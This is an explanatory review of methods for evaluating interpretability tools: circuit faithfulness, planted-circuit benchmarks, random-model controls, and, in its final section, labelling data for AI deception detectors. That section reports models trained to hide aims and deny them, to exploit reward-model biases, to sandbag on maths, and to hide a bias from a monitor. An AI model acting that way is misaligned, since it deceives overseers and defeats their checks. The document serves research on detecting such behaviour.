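Even with resampling, faithfulness favoured the worse circuit in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. These rates are higher than for the edited circuits, but repeated runs of one method tend to produce circuits of similar quality, which are easy to misrank, and most of the losses were small. The median loss was 0.67 percentage points, or two of each circuit's 300 answers on a task with one answer per prompt. A new set of prompts could easily reverse such a gap. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs (0.7% of all pairs) had a loss of five points or more, compared with 9.5% of all pairs under zero replacement.

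### Restoring the intact model's signals

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. A circuit's components normally receive input from the rest of the model. When researchers replace that input, the components run under unfamiliar conditions, and the circuit that performs best under those conditions may not be the one that best reproduces the model.

To test this, they selected 100 pairs of circuits from the second experiment that faithfulness had misranked on both sets of prompts, each with a loss of at least half a point. They left the circuits unchanged but restored the intact model's own activations in some of the connections outside them. In 96 of the 100 cases, they found a set of connections for which faithfulness favoured the better circuit on both sets of prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

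The result of 96 out of 100 supports the team's explanation, but less strongly than it appears to, because they tried up to 50 sets of connections per case and needed only one to work. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of reversing the ranking, at least one of the 50 would succeed about 95% of the time. The attempts weren't independent, so this is only an illustration. Testing on the second set of prompts shows that a reversal carries over to new prompts, but it doesn't show that the misranking had a special cause.

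Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls, which would have helped in interpreting the result. If restoring a few signals could just as often turn a correct ranking into a wrong one, the experiment would show that rankings are fragile, but not that restoration corrects them. The researchers also didn't remeasure the circuits' held-out agreement after restoring the signals, so "better" still refers to the original measurement.

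### Is held-out agreement a better reference?

The word "misranked" implies that held-out agreement gives the correct ranking, but the researchers chose that reference too. They measured it by running each circuit with resampled activations, which gives faithfulness an advantage when it also uses resampling. On Greater-Than, the rise from 4.4% to 53.4% shows that circuits that do well with zeros often do badly with resampled activations, but not which replacement better reflects how the circuit works inside the intact model. If the researchers had measured held-out agreement with zeros, resampling might have looked like the unreliable method.

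The two measures also differ in that faithfulness compares output probabilities, while held-out agreement compares only the final answers. Suppose the intact model gives "Mary" 51% and "John" 49%. One circuit gives them 49% and 51%, so its KL divergence from the model is only 0.0008, but its answer is "John". Another gives them 95% and 5%, so its answer matches the model's, but its divergence is 0.80. The first circuit scores better on faithfulness but worse on held-out agreement. It is arguably the better account of a model that gives the two names nearly equal probability. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures can differ in this way, but their results don't separate such cases from real failures of faithfulness.

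On Greater-Than, the held-out measure counts an answer as right if the second year is later than the first, whatever the intact model answered. A circuit would therefore lose credit for reproducing one of the model's mistakes. This means the most striking result in the first experiment compares faithfulness to the model with success at the task. The difference between the two is small if the intact model rarely makes a mistake on this task.

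On the other tasks, held-out agreement includes the model's mistakes, but they have little effect on the score if they are rare. The published indirect-object circuit reached 99% agreement, but a circuit that reproduced hardly any of the model's errors could also reach that score.

Despite these objections, faithfulness remains an unreliable way to choose between circuits. Two reasonable comparisons with the same intact model often rank circuits differently, and with zero replacement the differences are often too large to be near-ties. Changing the scoring formula didn't help much. With resampling, the logit difference misranked 16.4% of the pairs of discovered circuits on the language-model tasks, a similar score based on probabilities misranked 17.6%, and the KL divergence misranked 18.0%.

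Researchers also can't avoid the problem by leaving the rest of the model intact. If every connection outside a circuit carried its normal signal, the output would match the intact model's whatever the circuit contained, and every circuit would get a perfect score. A test has to disturb the model to tell circuits apart. Researchers can at least compare circuits under several replacement values. If the circuits' ranking changes, they need a reason to prefer one value. Their preference could depend on whether the explanation is meant to cover the choice to output a name or only the choice between "Mary" and "John".

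## Can interpretability methods be tested on mechanisms known in advance?

Researchers who compare two circuits in GPT-2 small can't look up which one is right. The model learned its task through training, and nobody has a complete description of how it produces its answers. Researchers use faithfulness scores as a substitute, but the worse circuit sometimes scores higher. To measure how accurately a discovery method finds circuits, they need a model whose mechanism they already know.

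### Circuits that people have found

Early evaluations mostly relied on circuits researchers had worked out by hand, such as the 26 heads Wang and colleagues identified for the Mary and John prompts. An evaluator treats the circuit as an answer key and computes the method's precision (the share of the heads it reports that are in the key) and recall (the share of the heads in the key that it reports).

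Suppose a model uses 25 attention heads for a task, but researchers found only 20 of them and used those as the answer key. Method A reports all 25 heads. Its recall is 100%, but its precision is only 80% because the five heads missing from the key count as false positives. Method B reports only the 20 heads in the key and scores 100% on both measures. B therefore scores higher than A, even though A found the whole mechanism.

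The indirect-object circuit may well be incomplete in this way. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH* that circuits like this one aren't completely faithful, so there is no guarantee that the model uses them.

Low recall is also hard to interpret. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that each combination of search method and scoring measure found a different part of the indirect-object circuit, and none found all of it. The methods may have missed heads that matter. But the key also includes backup heads, which do little until someone removes the heads they back up, so leaving them out is reasonable for a method that tests one head at a time.

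A hand-made answer key also favours methods that resemble the researchers' own. Wang and colleagues found the attention heads in their key by patching activations. If patching tends to overlook some type of component, both the key and the results of an automated patching method will probably omit it, and the evaluator won't notice.

### Compiled models

Researchers don't have to discover a mechanism they wrote themselves. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the same type of network as GPT-2. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations match what a transformer can do. One type of operation changes the value at each position separately, as GPT-2's per-token blocks do. The other selects some positions and averages the values there, as an attention head does.

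One example program computes the share of tokens so far that are the letter x, like the tiny model in the replacement-value experiment. Given "xacx", its first operation marks each x, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. Its second operation averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr compiles the program in six steps:

1. Draw a graph of the operations and their inputs.
2. List every value that each operation could produce. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the length of the text are limited.
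3. Translate each operation into a ready-made block, either an attention head or a per-token block.
4. Assign the blocks to layers, so that each one comes after the blocks it depends on.
5. Reserve separate dimensions of the model's internal vectors for each variable, and stack the blocks.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

The resulting model has 14 internal dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the running share. The first and last of its four layers do nothing, because Tracr's models have to alternate attention and per-token layers. A researcher therefore knows exactly which components the computation uses.

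Unlike trained models, compiled models have mostly zero weights and activations. They also give each variable its own dimension, whereas trained models seem to store many variables in overlapping directions. A discovery method could do well on a compiled model by reporting every component whose output isn't zero, but in GPT-2 small that would be nearly all of them.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make the models more realistic by training a projection that compresses the variables into fewer dimensions. Compression removed unnecessary variables and made the less important ones overlap. But Gupta and colleagues note that components that were entirely zero before compression remain zero.

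### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta and colleagues keep the compiled program as a specification and train a new network to carry it out. Their collection, InterpBench, contains 85 small networks that follow Tracr programs and one that follows a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit.

In the simplified circuit, the first component outputs the position where the repeated name first appeared, the second looks up the name at that position, and the third raises the score of every other name. On the Mary and John prompt, the first component outputs the position of "John", so the circuit answers "Mary". On "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Gary gave a drink to", it outputs the position of the first name. If we substitute that output into the Mary and John run, the circuit should suppress "Mary" and answer "John".

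During training, the researchers make swaps like this in both the specification and the part of the network assigned to the same step, and penalize the network if its answer differs from the specification's. This existing technique, interchange intervention training, does not restrict the rest of the network, so components outside the circuit can also influence the network's answers even when it matches the specification on every swap.

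The team therefore added a second penalty. They swapped the activations of components outside the circuit and penalized the network if its answer changed. A third penalty was for ordinary wrong answers.

They trained the 16 main networks until they passed both kinds of swap on every validation example. They then swapped each component's activations on test data and counted how often the output changed. Components in the circuit had large effects, and those outside it had little effect. In networks trained without the second penalty, some components outside the circuit also had large effects.

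Mean replacement also separated the two groups, but zero replacement didn't. The second penalty makes the outputs of outside components constant across the task's inputs without making them zero, so the rest of the network can rely on the constant. Gupta and colleagues accept that the planted circuits may therefore not be entirely true, but they also consider zero replacement unreliable. As in the tiny model that tracked positions, the right replacement depends on what the explanation should cover.

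InterpBench tests how realistic its networks are by comparing them with ordinarily trained networks and compiled models in two ways. For one task, the weights in a layer of the InterpBench network had a distribution much closer to the ordinary network's than the compiled model's weights did. The paper also reports running the search method ACDC on all three types of network and replacing the parts it rejected with averages. As ACDC's threshold varied, the accuracy of the InterpBench networks followed that of the ordinary networks more closely than the compiled models' accuracy did. But the ordinary networks were small and trained on the same narrow tasks, so these results are not evidence that InterpBench networks resemble GPT-2 or larger models.

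### Which methods find the planted circuits?

InterpBench evaluates a method by its AUROC, the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen connection in the circuit a higher score than a randomly chosen connection outside it. A perfect method has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of about 0.5.

On InterpBench, ACDC beat subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep. A randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork-probing score about 74% of the time (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, which used a few tasks and hand-found circuits, didn't show which of the two methods was better. ACDC and EAP-IG scored too similarly on InterpBench to tell which was better.

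Plain EAP did poorly, and the team found that the gradients it relies on were very small. Training the networks until they passed every swap may have made the gradients small, in which case EAP could do better on a natural model than its score here suggests.

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, tried to add 30 more programs to InterpBench and kept the eight whose networks passed their check. So InterpBench may underrepresent mechanisms that are hard to plant. They tested two new methods on 16 held-out networks and got median AUROCs of 0.946 and 0.950.

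The method that scored 0.946 needs planted circuits for training as well as testing. It learns to recognize a circuit's connections from 25 networks whose circuits are known, and is then applied to new networks. Because all these networks share the same special training, the method may partly have learned to detect traces of that training. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to models of this type.

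### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

By contrast, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses natural models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and has no complete answer key. The tasks are indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions.

In the circuit track, a method has to supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections upwards. The benchmark computes how much of the full model's preference for the right answer each circuit recovers, using activations from a fixed alternative prompt as replacement values. It then plots the recovered share f against circuit size and takes two areas:

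CPR = area under f

CMD = area between f and 1.

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how strongly a circuit favors the correct answer relative to the full model, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuit's behavior is from the full model's, so lower is better. A circuit that recovers 150% of the full model's preference for the correct answer scores better on CPR but worse on CMD than one that recovers 100%. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report a CPR of 3.20 for EAP-IG on indirect objects in Gemma 2. Averaged over circuit sizes, those circuits recovered more than three times the full model's preference, so they describe the model poorly even though they do well at the task.

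EAP-IG did best overall in the original comparison. Its main version had CMD scores between 0.00 and 0.22 on the natural models, while random circuits scored around 0.7. Three teams later submitted improved methods to the shared task. For example, averaging the scores of four methods raised CPR on GPT-2 small to 2.43, from 1.85 for EAP-IG. CMD had less room to improve because it was already close to zero on several tasks.

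Mueller and colleagues also trained one network with a planted indirect-object circuit, so researchers can compare how the same methods perform on planted and natural mechanisms for one task.

| Method | Planted circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching each connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
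| EAP, mean replacement | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, alternative prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, activations version | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Across all ten methods, rankings on the planted circuit did not correlate with rankings on GPT-2 small (Kendall's tau was 0, leaving out ties). For Qwen, tau was 0.45. Patching each connection, for example, was the best method on GPT-2 small but did worse than random scores on the planted circuit. EAP with mean replacement was second-best on the planted circuit and mediocre on GPT-2 small.

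The columns use different measures as well as different models, so this comparison doesn't prove that planted circuits are a poor guide to natural ones. CMD uses activations from an alternative prompt, which favours methods that use them too. A method could find the right connections and still get a poor CMD because it chose them under another replacement value. Mueller and colleagues also ran the patching method on fewer examples because it is slow, and there was only one planted network. Computing CMD on the planted network as well would help separate these explanations. None of the methods submitted to the shared task has a score on the planted circuit.

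The benchmark's other track tests whether a method can find where a model stores an intermediate value. One hypothesis is that a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying a one, as in 17 + 25. If a method has found where the model stores the carry, inserting the value from 30 + 47, which has no carry, while the model computes 17 + 25 should change its answer from 42 to 32. The score is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

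Distributed alignment search, which uses the hypothesis to learn the right directions in the model's activations, performed best overall. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's raw dimensions. These networks learn to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. Researchers hope each feature represents one concept.

Even the best method predicted the effect of swapping the carry only 65% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B's best layer. The method may have failed, or Llama may not add by carrying. In a model with a planted carry, the same result would count as a failure of the method, because the model is known to carry.

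### When do two circuits count as the same?

An evaluator who compares a circuit with an answer key, or with another circuit, has to decide what to compare, and Sheng and Fu showed that much can depend on this choice. They trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs. Because they had written the proof rules, they knew the structure of the task, but not how the models carried it out.

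They compared the circuits of an ordinary model and of one in which 75% of the weights were zero. From each circuit, they took the ten attention heads with the most connections and measured the overlap as

(heads in both sets) / (heads in either set).

The average overlap was 0.666, which is what two sets of ten heads would give if they shared eight. But many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties by choosing whichever came first in its list, so it tended to pick the same heads from both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, without changing the circuits or their scores, the overlap fell to 0.028, equivalent to sharing about half a head.

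A high overlap can also be due to circuit size. In repeated extractions from a single model, groups of connections overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, but random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77. Between the two models, the groups overlapped by 0.163, compared with 0.155 for a random baseline.

Other claims held up better. The ranking of circuit sizes across training conditions stayed the same when the team repeated an extraction or represented attention differently. Removing components also supported a claim about their function. In the model with 75% zero weights, the team removed the components that appeared only in the circuits for proofs combining several rules. Accuracy on those proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94.0%, depending on the task, while accuracy on single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5% or higher. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report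 the extraction rule, the tie-breaking rule and a random baseline along with any overlap.

### What methods find in random models

Interpretability methods can also be tested on a model with random weights. Such a model hasn't learned anything, so any learned mechanism a method finds in it is a false positive.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for the matches expected by chance. The paper runs a similar test on a randomly initialized language model, using 300 sentences from film reviews. Many of the model's activations correlated with whether a sentence was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations predicted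 whether sentences were positive with some success.

Correcting for the number of tests removes the correlations, but the classifier succeeds for a different reason. Random weights scramble the input without erasing it, so a classifier can still learn to detect a word like "awful". Its accuracy shows that the information is present but doesn't show that the model computed anything from it.

The paper recommends applying the same method to randomized copies of the model. If the trained model's result beats those from all B copies, the p-value is

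1 / (B + 1),

which is just under 0.05 for 20 copies. Researchers can also randomize a single layer or shuffle the labels, depending on which claim they want to test.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this control to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on the activations of Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of randomized versions of the same models. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used the description to judge whether marked words activated the feature. In the largest model, the descriptions worked about as well for random weights as for trained ones, but in the smallest, the trained version scored higher.

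The features did differ. In the randomized models, a typical feature responded to one word or a few in every layer, while features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words. The usual score did not reflect this difference because a description like "responds to the word *the*" is easy to get right.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the autoencoder instead of the model. They set part of it to random values, kept that part fixed or nearly fixed, and trained the rest. These versions scored about as well as fully trained autoencoders. They scored 0.87 compared with 0.90 on how well descriptions fit the features, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on making targeted edits to the model's knowledge.

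Another experiment tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features, each a direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. Three of the types explained around 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth recovered 43%.

This gap may be partly explained by some features being far more common than others. Under the distribution the team used, the most common 8% of features account for more than half of all activations, so an autoencoder can explain much of the variance without recovering the rest. But in a second test, where every feature was equally common, one type of autoencoder still explained about 67% of the variance while recovering only three of the 3,200 features. The type that had done best before recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible.

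A random control can show that a score doesn't depend on learning, but an explanation that passes may still be wrong, since even a wrong explanation can fit the trained model much better than a random one. Failing doesn't prove an explanation wrong either, because a feature that detects the word "the" may be a real feature of both models.

### From planted mechanisms to natural ones

Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case test and argue that if a method can't find these circuits, it won't give faithful results in leading language models. But if EAP failed because of unusually small gradients, the same problem may not arise in natural models. A failure is more informative if it comes from something natural models share, such as overlapping variables.

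Success on InterpBench is also limited evidence that a method will work on a natural model. Each InterpBench network does a single task, and its training removes the influence of everything outside the circuit, whereas GPT-2 small does many tasks and has backup heads. A method that tests one connection at a time could recover every planted circuit and still miss any natural mechanism that exists in two copies, because removing either copy changes little. To support a claim about GPT-2, researchers would need to plant duplicated mechanisms and check that the method finds both copies. In general, a planted test supports a claim about a natural model only if it includes the features that make the natural model hard to explain.

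A method can also be less precise in a larger model, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose a planted network has 100 connections, of which 20 are in the circuit. A method that finds 90% of those and wrongly reports 5% of the others will report 18 correct connections and four wrong ones, a precision of 82%. In a natural model with 10,000 connections, of which 50 are in the circuit, the same error rates give 45 correct connections and about 500 wrong ones. Precision falls to 8%, although the method's AUROC could be identical in both models.

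To reach 90% precision in the larger model, the method could wrongly report only about one in 2,000 of the connections outside the circuit. By the 3/n rule for clean audits, showing that it meets this standard would take tests on about 6,000 such connections without an error, and more if errors tend to occur together. A network with 80 such connections is too small to show this. Researchers would have to test the method on many planted networks or much larger ones, or test each reported connection in the natural model.

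## Where can trusted labels for deception come from?

Researchers who plant a circuit in a model know what they built, but they don't know in the same way whether a model meant to deceive someone. Suppose a model says that the capital of Australia is Sydney. It may have made a mistake, be playing a character who thinks so, or be obeying an instruction to give wrong answers. It may also know that the answer is Canberra and want the user to believe otherwise. An answer key can show that the statement is false, but not which explanation is right.

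Researchers want to build deception detectors, many of which are probes (small classifiers trained on a model's activations). To measure a probe's sensitivity and specificity, they need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that the field lacks such examples. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to make someone believe something false in order to bring about some outcome. A label of strategic deception is therefore a claim about the model's beliefs and goals as well as its words.

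### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

Some behaviour misleads others without being planned. An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what she thinks her opponent will conclude. If she learned that he had seen her cards, she would stop. Smith and colleagues recommend testing models in a similar way, by changing what the target knows and watching whether the model's behaviour changes.

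They apply this distinction to an earlier experiment with a model that summarized loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which the monitor didn't catch. The model may have planned to hide its bias, or just picked up a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues expect it was a habit because the training was so narrow, but they say it would take further investigation to tell.

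Role-play is another obstacle. In one prompt from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent covering up an incident, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its own stiff posture and steady voice, then assured him that everything was secure. MASK would label this dishonest because it contradicts facts in the prompt, but the description of posture and voice suggests that the model was writing fiction. When asked who was most likely to have written such prompts, Gemini often named an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications. The question itself may have made the model consider who wrote them, so its answer is weak evidence of what it assumed while playing the agent.

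A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues used a system prompt to tell Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba, Gemini kept saying so until they pressed it with strong evidence or prompts resembling jailbreaks. When the prompt instead said "Pretend you are Qwen", Gemini stopped claiming to be Qwen as soon as they told it to stop role-playing. They conclude that the first prompt had changed the model's belief, so its claim to be Qwen was better described as honest. Another explanation is that "stop role-playing" cancels an instruction to pretend but not a plain statement that the model is Qwen.

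We can usually guess what an animal wants and infer what it believes from what it does, but we are unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs, and its only actions in a conversation are more statements. Several combinations of beliefs and goals can therefore explain the same transcript.

### Labeling falsehoods instead of intent

Builders of detectors can reply by setting an easier target. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, leave out intent and label "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. They accept three kinds of evidence for a belief:

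- The conversation clearly establishes the fact, for example through the output of a tool.
- The model states the fact when it has no incentive to deny it, and denies it under pressure.
- The model did well on training data that it could have learned only by absorbing the fact.

The first kind is the easiest to collect, because the label doesn't depend on which model is being tested. FIBS uses this kind of label for its 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a falsehood. Most of them are existing conversations with an added question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a reply that is either true or false.

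These labels reliably record that a reply contradicts the conversation. But almost none of the models the team probed had written any of the replies, which came from other models or the researchers. A probe could learn to recognize contradictory text without learning anything about how a model lies by choice, so the team also tested its probes on models' own behaviour.

Smith and colleagues had considered this approach and called it promising, but warned that it faces the same obstacles. A model can make a false statement by reflex, while playing a role, or because it has come to believe it. The approach also misses statements that are true but misleading. For example, if a programmer asks how the tests went, the model can mislead them without saying anything false by listing only the tests that passed.

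### Telling a model to lie

The easiest way to get a model to lie is to instruct it to. For *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute asked models trivia questions and kept those that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They then asked those questions again with one of 64 prompts that encourage lying or one of 64 that encourage honesty. For each answer, they know which prompt the model was given, whether the answer was false, and that the model could give the right one. This doesn't establish whether the model believed it was deceiving anyone, and the researchers accept that some role-play prompts may have changed its beliefs.

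The instruction to lie also gives the detector something other than the lie itself to detect. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) describes an early detector that asks a model unrelated questions after a suspected lie. It could report a lie even when the model had been told to lie but had not been asked a question or given a false answer. When the researchers replaced a truthful model's correct answers with wrong ones, the detector still gave a low probability of lying. It seems to have picked up a disposition to lie, which is useful to know about but isn't what the label recorded.

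Honest examples can be ambiguous too. Suppose a model holds a secret bit, 1, and the task requires a truthful answer. The true answer and the answer the task prescribes are then both 1, so a probe trained on such examples could learn either. If a new task requires a lie, the true answer is still 1 but the prescribed answer is 0. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that if a probe scores an AUROC of 0.376 as a truth detector on such lies, it scores 0.624 as a detector of the prescribed answer, where random guessing would score about 0.5. More examples of the same kind can't determine which one the probe learned, so the training set has to include cases where the two answers differ.

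Some datasets use pressure, rather than an instruction, to get a model to lie. Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and lying replies, includes questions about hazardous knowledge. If a model answers correctly in harmless contexts but wrongly when the answer seems dangerous, the dataset labels the wrong answer a lie. When Smith and colleagues tried an early version on Gemma 3 27B, the model often gave a wrong letter and then said it was deliberately obstructing the user, so it probably wasn't trying to deceive them.

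Cooney and colleagues had another model check the recorded answers behind one set of these labels. It disagreed with 13% of those for "honest" replies and 34% of those for "lying" ones. A model can lie about something it is mistaken about, so 34% is not the error rate of the lie labels. But if the recorded answer is wrong, a model that matched it earlier may have been guessing, and its later answer may be a second guess rather than a lie. The same doubts apply to research that reuses the labels. For example, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses Liars' Bench to train and test its lie detectors, including on the questions about hazardous knowledge.

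### Training in a hidden aim

Researchers can also train a model to pursue some aim and deny it. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such publicly available models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. For three families, the developers had checked only that the model misbehaved as intended. For another three, the developers had kept a secret word, an instruction or a trigger phrase out of the training data, but the model could still have learned a pattern of responses without representing any secret.

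The remaining family had the strongest evidence. Its makers trained some models to assume that the user was a man and others to assume that the user was a woman, and trained all of them to deny knowing the user's gender. But in new tests, the original version trained to assume that the user was a woman assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues built a model to study auditing for hidden objectives, and the survey rates it as one of the best-verified cases. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit the biases of a reward model (a program that scores answers during training) and to refuse to confess. Haiku also exploited biases that the researchers had held out of that training, which is hard to explain as a memorized response. This is good evidence that Haiku had a general aim, but it doesn't show whether that aim was active when the model denied it.

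A model's own confession isn't enough to label it deceptive. Llama 3.3 70B, the basis for many of the surveyed models, falsely confessed to four hidden behaviours that nobody had trained it to have, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions.

Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models that reason in writing before they answer. When asked to translate a diary entry into French, one model reasoned that the user was female and chose feminine word endings. When the user asked whether it knew her gender, it reasoned that it did but should deny it, and then denied knowing. The team kept only responses whose reasoning showed the relevant belief. On new questions where gender mattered only indirectly, the models trained to hold a belief about the user's gender acted on it in 60% or 78% of cases, depending on the base model.

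Detectors that worked on prompted lies did much worse on these models. One probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, and a detector based on unrelated questions fell from 0.85 to 0.50. Both also did poorly when the team only prompted a model to keep the gender secret, so training alone doesn't explain the drop. A probe that reads the model's answer to "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. It did well on the prompted secret, which suggests that training contributed to its drop.

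Hollinsworth and colleagues had more success with seven of these hidden behaviours and an eighth that they trained themselves. They asked each model about its own hidden aim and about aims it didn't have. The same denial could be a lie from one model and the truth from another, so a reader couldn't tell which it was from the transcript. For five of the eight models, their probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997. But measuring how strongly the model leaned towards admitting a lie worked about as well on average, so these models weren't hiding much.

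The probe's lowest AUROC, 0.63, was on a model trained to underperform on maths questions asked in English. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the label may be wrong rather than the probe, because the model may not have believed that it had this aim when they asked. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. This fits their explanation, but the example may just have made the lie easier to detect. If researchers question labels mainly where a detector fails, their corrections can only make it look better, just as models' scores on PHYBench could only rise when physicists reviewed only the failures.

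Researchers know what they trained into models like these and what the models did afterwards, but the results may not transfer to lies that arise in other ways. The 13 models learned from examples written under a prompt that described the hidden behaviour, and all came from two closely related base models.

### Reading the model's reasoning

If a model writes that it will mislead the user and then does so, the label "deceptive" is fairly secure. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of evidence on a large scale. Its judge, GPT-5-Nano, used the question, the model's reasoning and answer, and a reference answer to decide whether each response was deceptive. The judge agreed well with human annotators (F1 of 0.916 for deceptive responses). But this agreement shows only that the judge and people interpret the transcripts similarly, and neither has access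 to an intention that the model left out of its reasoning.

Smith and colleagues accept labels based on a model's written reasoning for current models, because complex deception still seems to need such reasoning. They worry that these labels count all unstated deception as honest. Suppose the written reasoning shows an intention to deceive for only half of a model's deceptive answers. A detector that flags only this half would have a measured sensitivity of 100%, although its true sensitivity is 50%. A detector that flags both halves would look worse, because the unstated half would count as false alarms.

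This kind of label also favours detectors that read the same text. In tests by Cooney and colleagues, a language model that read the reasoning of the 13 trained models reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, well above the probes. The team attributes part of this lead to having kept only responses in which the belief was visible in the reasoning.

Asad and colleagues also asked models how likely their own answers were to be true. Low ratings identified deceptive responses with an AUROC of up to 0.99 when a prompt had asked for falsehoods, and up to 0.89 when it hadn't. But some models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely after a trigger, such as a female name in the question, rated their false answers as probably true. The method misses these answers, but it is unclear whether it should catch them, because they aren't lies if the training changed what the model takes to be true.

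### Human and model annotators

Annotators can check whether a statement contradicts a document, but their labels depend on which statement they are told to check. In one MASK scenario, a church building has rodents, and a visitor asks whether the staff know about them. The model admitted that they did, then invented a pest-control service and claimed that the rodents were nowhere near the sanctuary. MASK checks only whether the model denied that the staff knew, so it labeled the response honest. A language model judge that read the whole transcript labeled the response deceptive. When the judge and MASK disagreed, Smith and colleagues often agreed with the judge.

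They didn't adopt the judge's labels, because the judge would then score 100% by definition. Even a different judge's errors may resemble the detector's. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimated the label noise in FIBS at 0.74% by comparing the labels with Claude Fable 5's judgments, so the figure excludes any mistakes that the model shares with the labels.

Annotation also tends to be most reliable on easy cases. To test for politically motivated falsehoods in Chinese models, the same team had Claude Haiku 4.5 score answers from 0 to 100 for deceptiveness, and used only answers that scored above 90 or below 10. Excluding the rest gives cleaner labels, but a detector used in practice would also have to classify those answers.

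### Doing without labels for intent

For some purposes, researchers only need to know what a model did. If an agent copies a private file without permission to access it, a monitor should catch it whatever the agent believed. Cooney and colleagues consider detectors useful for this even if the detectors respond to misbehaviour in general rather than to lying. But behavioural labels can't support a claim about beliefs, such as "this model probably has no hidden goal".

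Smith and colleagues also suggest studying deception that arises naturally in agents, whose actions can contradict their statements. They expect these cases to be hard to label as well, since each may have several innocent explanations. Another option is to train a detector on simple lies. It might also work on strategic deception, but nobody can test this without some examples of strategic deception.

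Their most promising way around the problem is to use a game in which lying helps a player win. If two equally skilled players each win half their games, and giving one of them a lie detector raises her share of wins, the detector provides useful information, and nobody has to label any statements to show this. The detector could still have learned a shortcut, such as recognizing which role a player holds, so researchers would have to test it on other games too.

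### When deception is rare

Even a small rate of label errors can ruin a test if deception is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 transcripts are deceptive and are all labeled correctly, but 1% of the honest transcripts are also labeled deceptive. Then 99 of the 199 transcripts labeled deceptive are honest.

| | Labeled deceptive | Labeled honest |
|---|---|---|
| Truly deceptive | 100 | 0 |
| Truly honest | 99 | 9,801 |

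A perfect detector flags exactly the 100 deceptive transcripts. According to the labels there are 199, so its measured sensitivity is 100/199, or about 50%. In general, if a share π of transcripts is deceptive and the labels wrongly mark a share f of the honest ones, a perfect detector's measured sensitivity is

π / [π + (1 − π)f].

A perfect detector would score 99% against the same labels if half of the transcripts were deceptive, but only 9% if one in 1,000 were. When 1% are deceptive, it scores at least 90% only if the labels wrongly mark no more than about 0.11% of the honest transcripts as deceptive. If evaluators knew f, they could correct for it, as they can for a judge with known error rates, but measuring f requires the trusted labels they lack.

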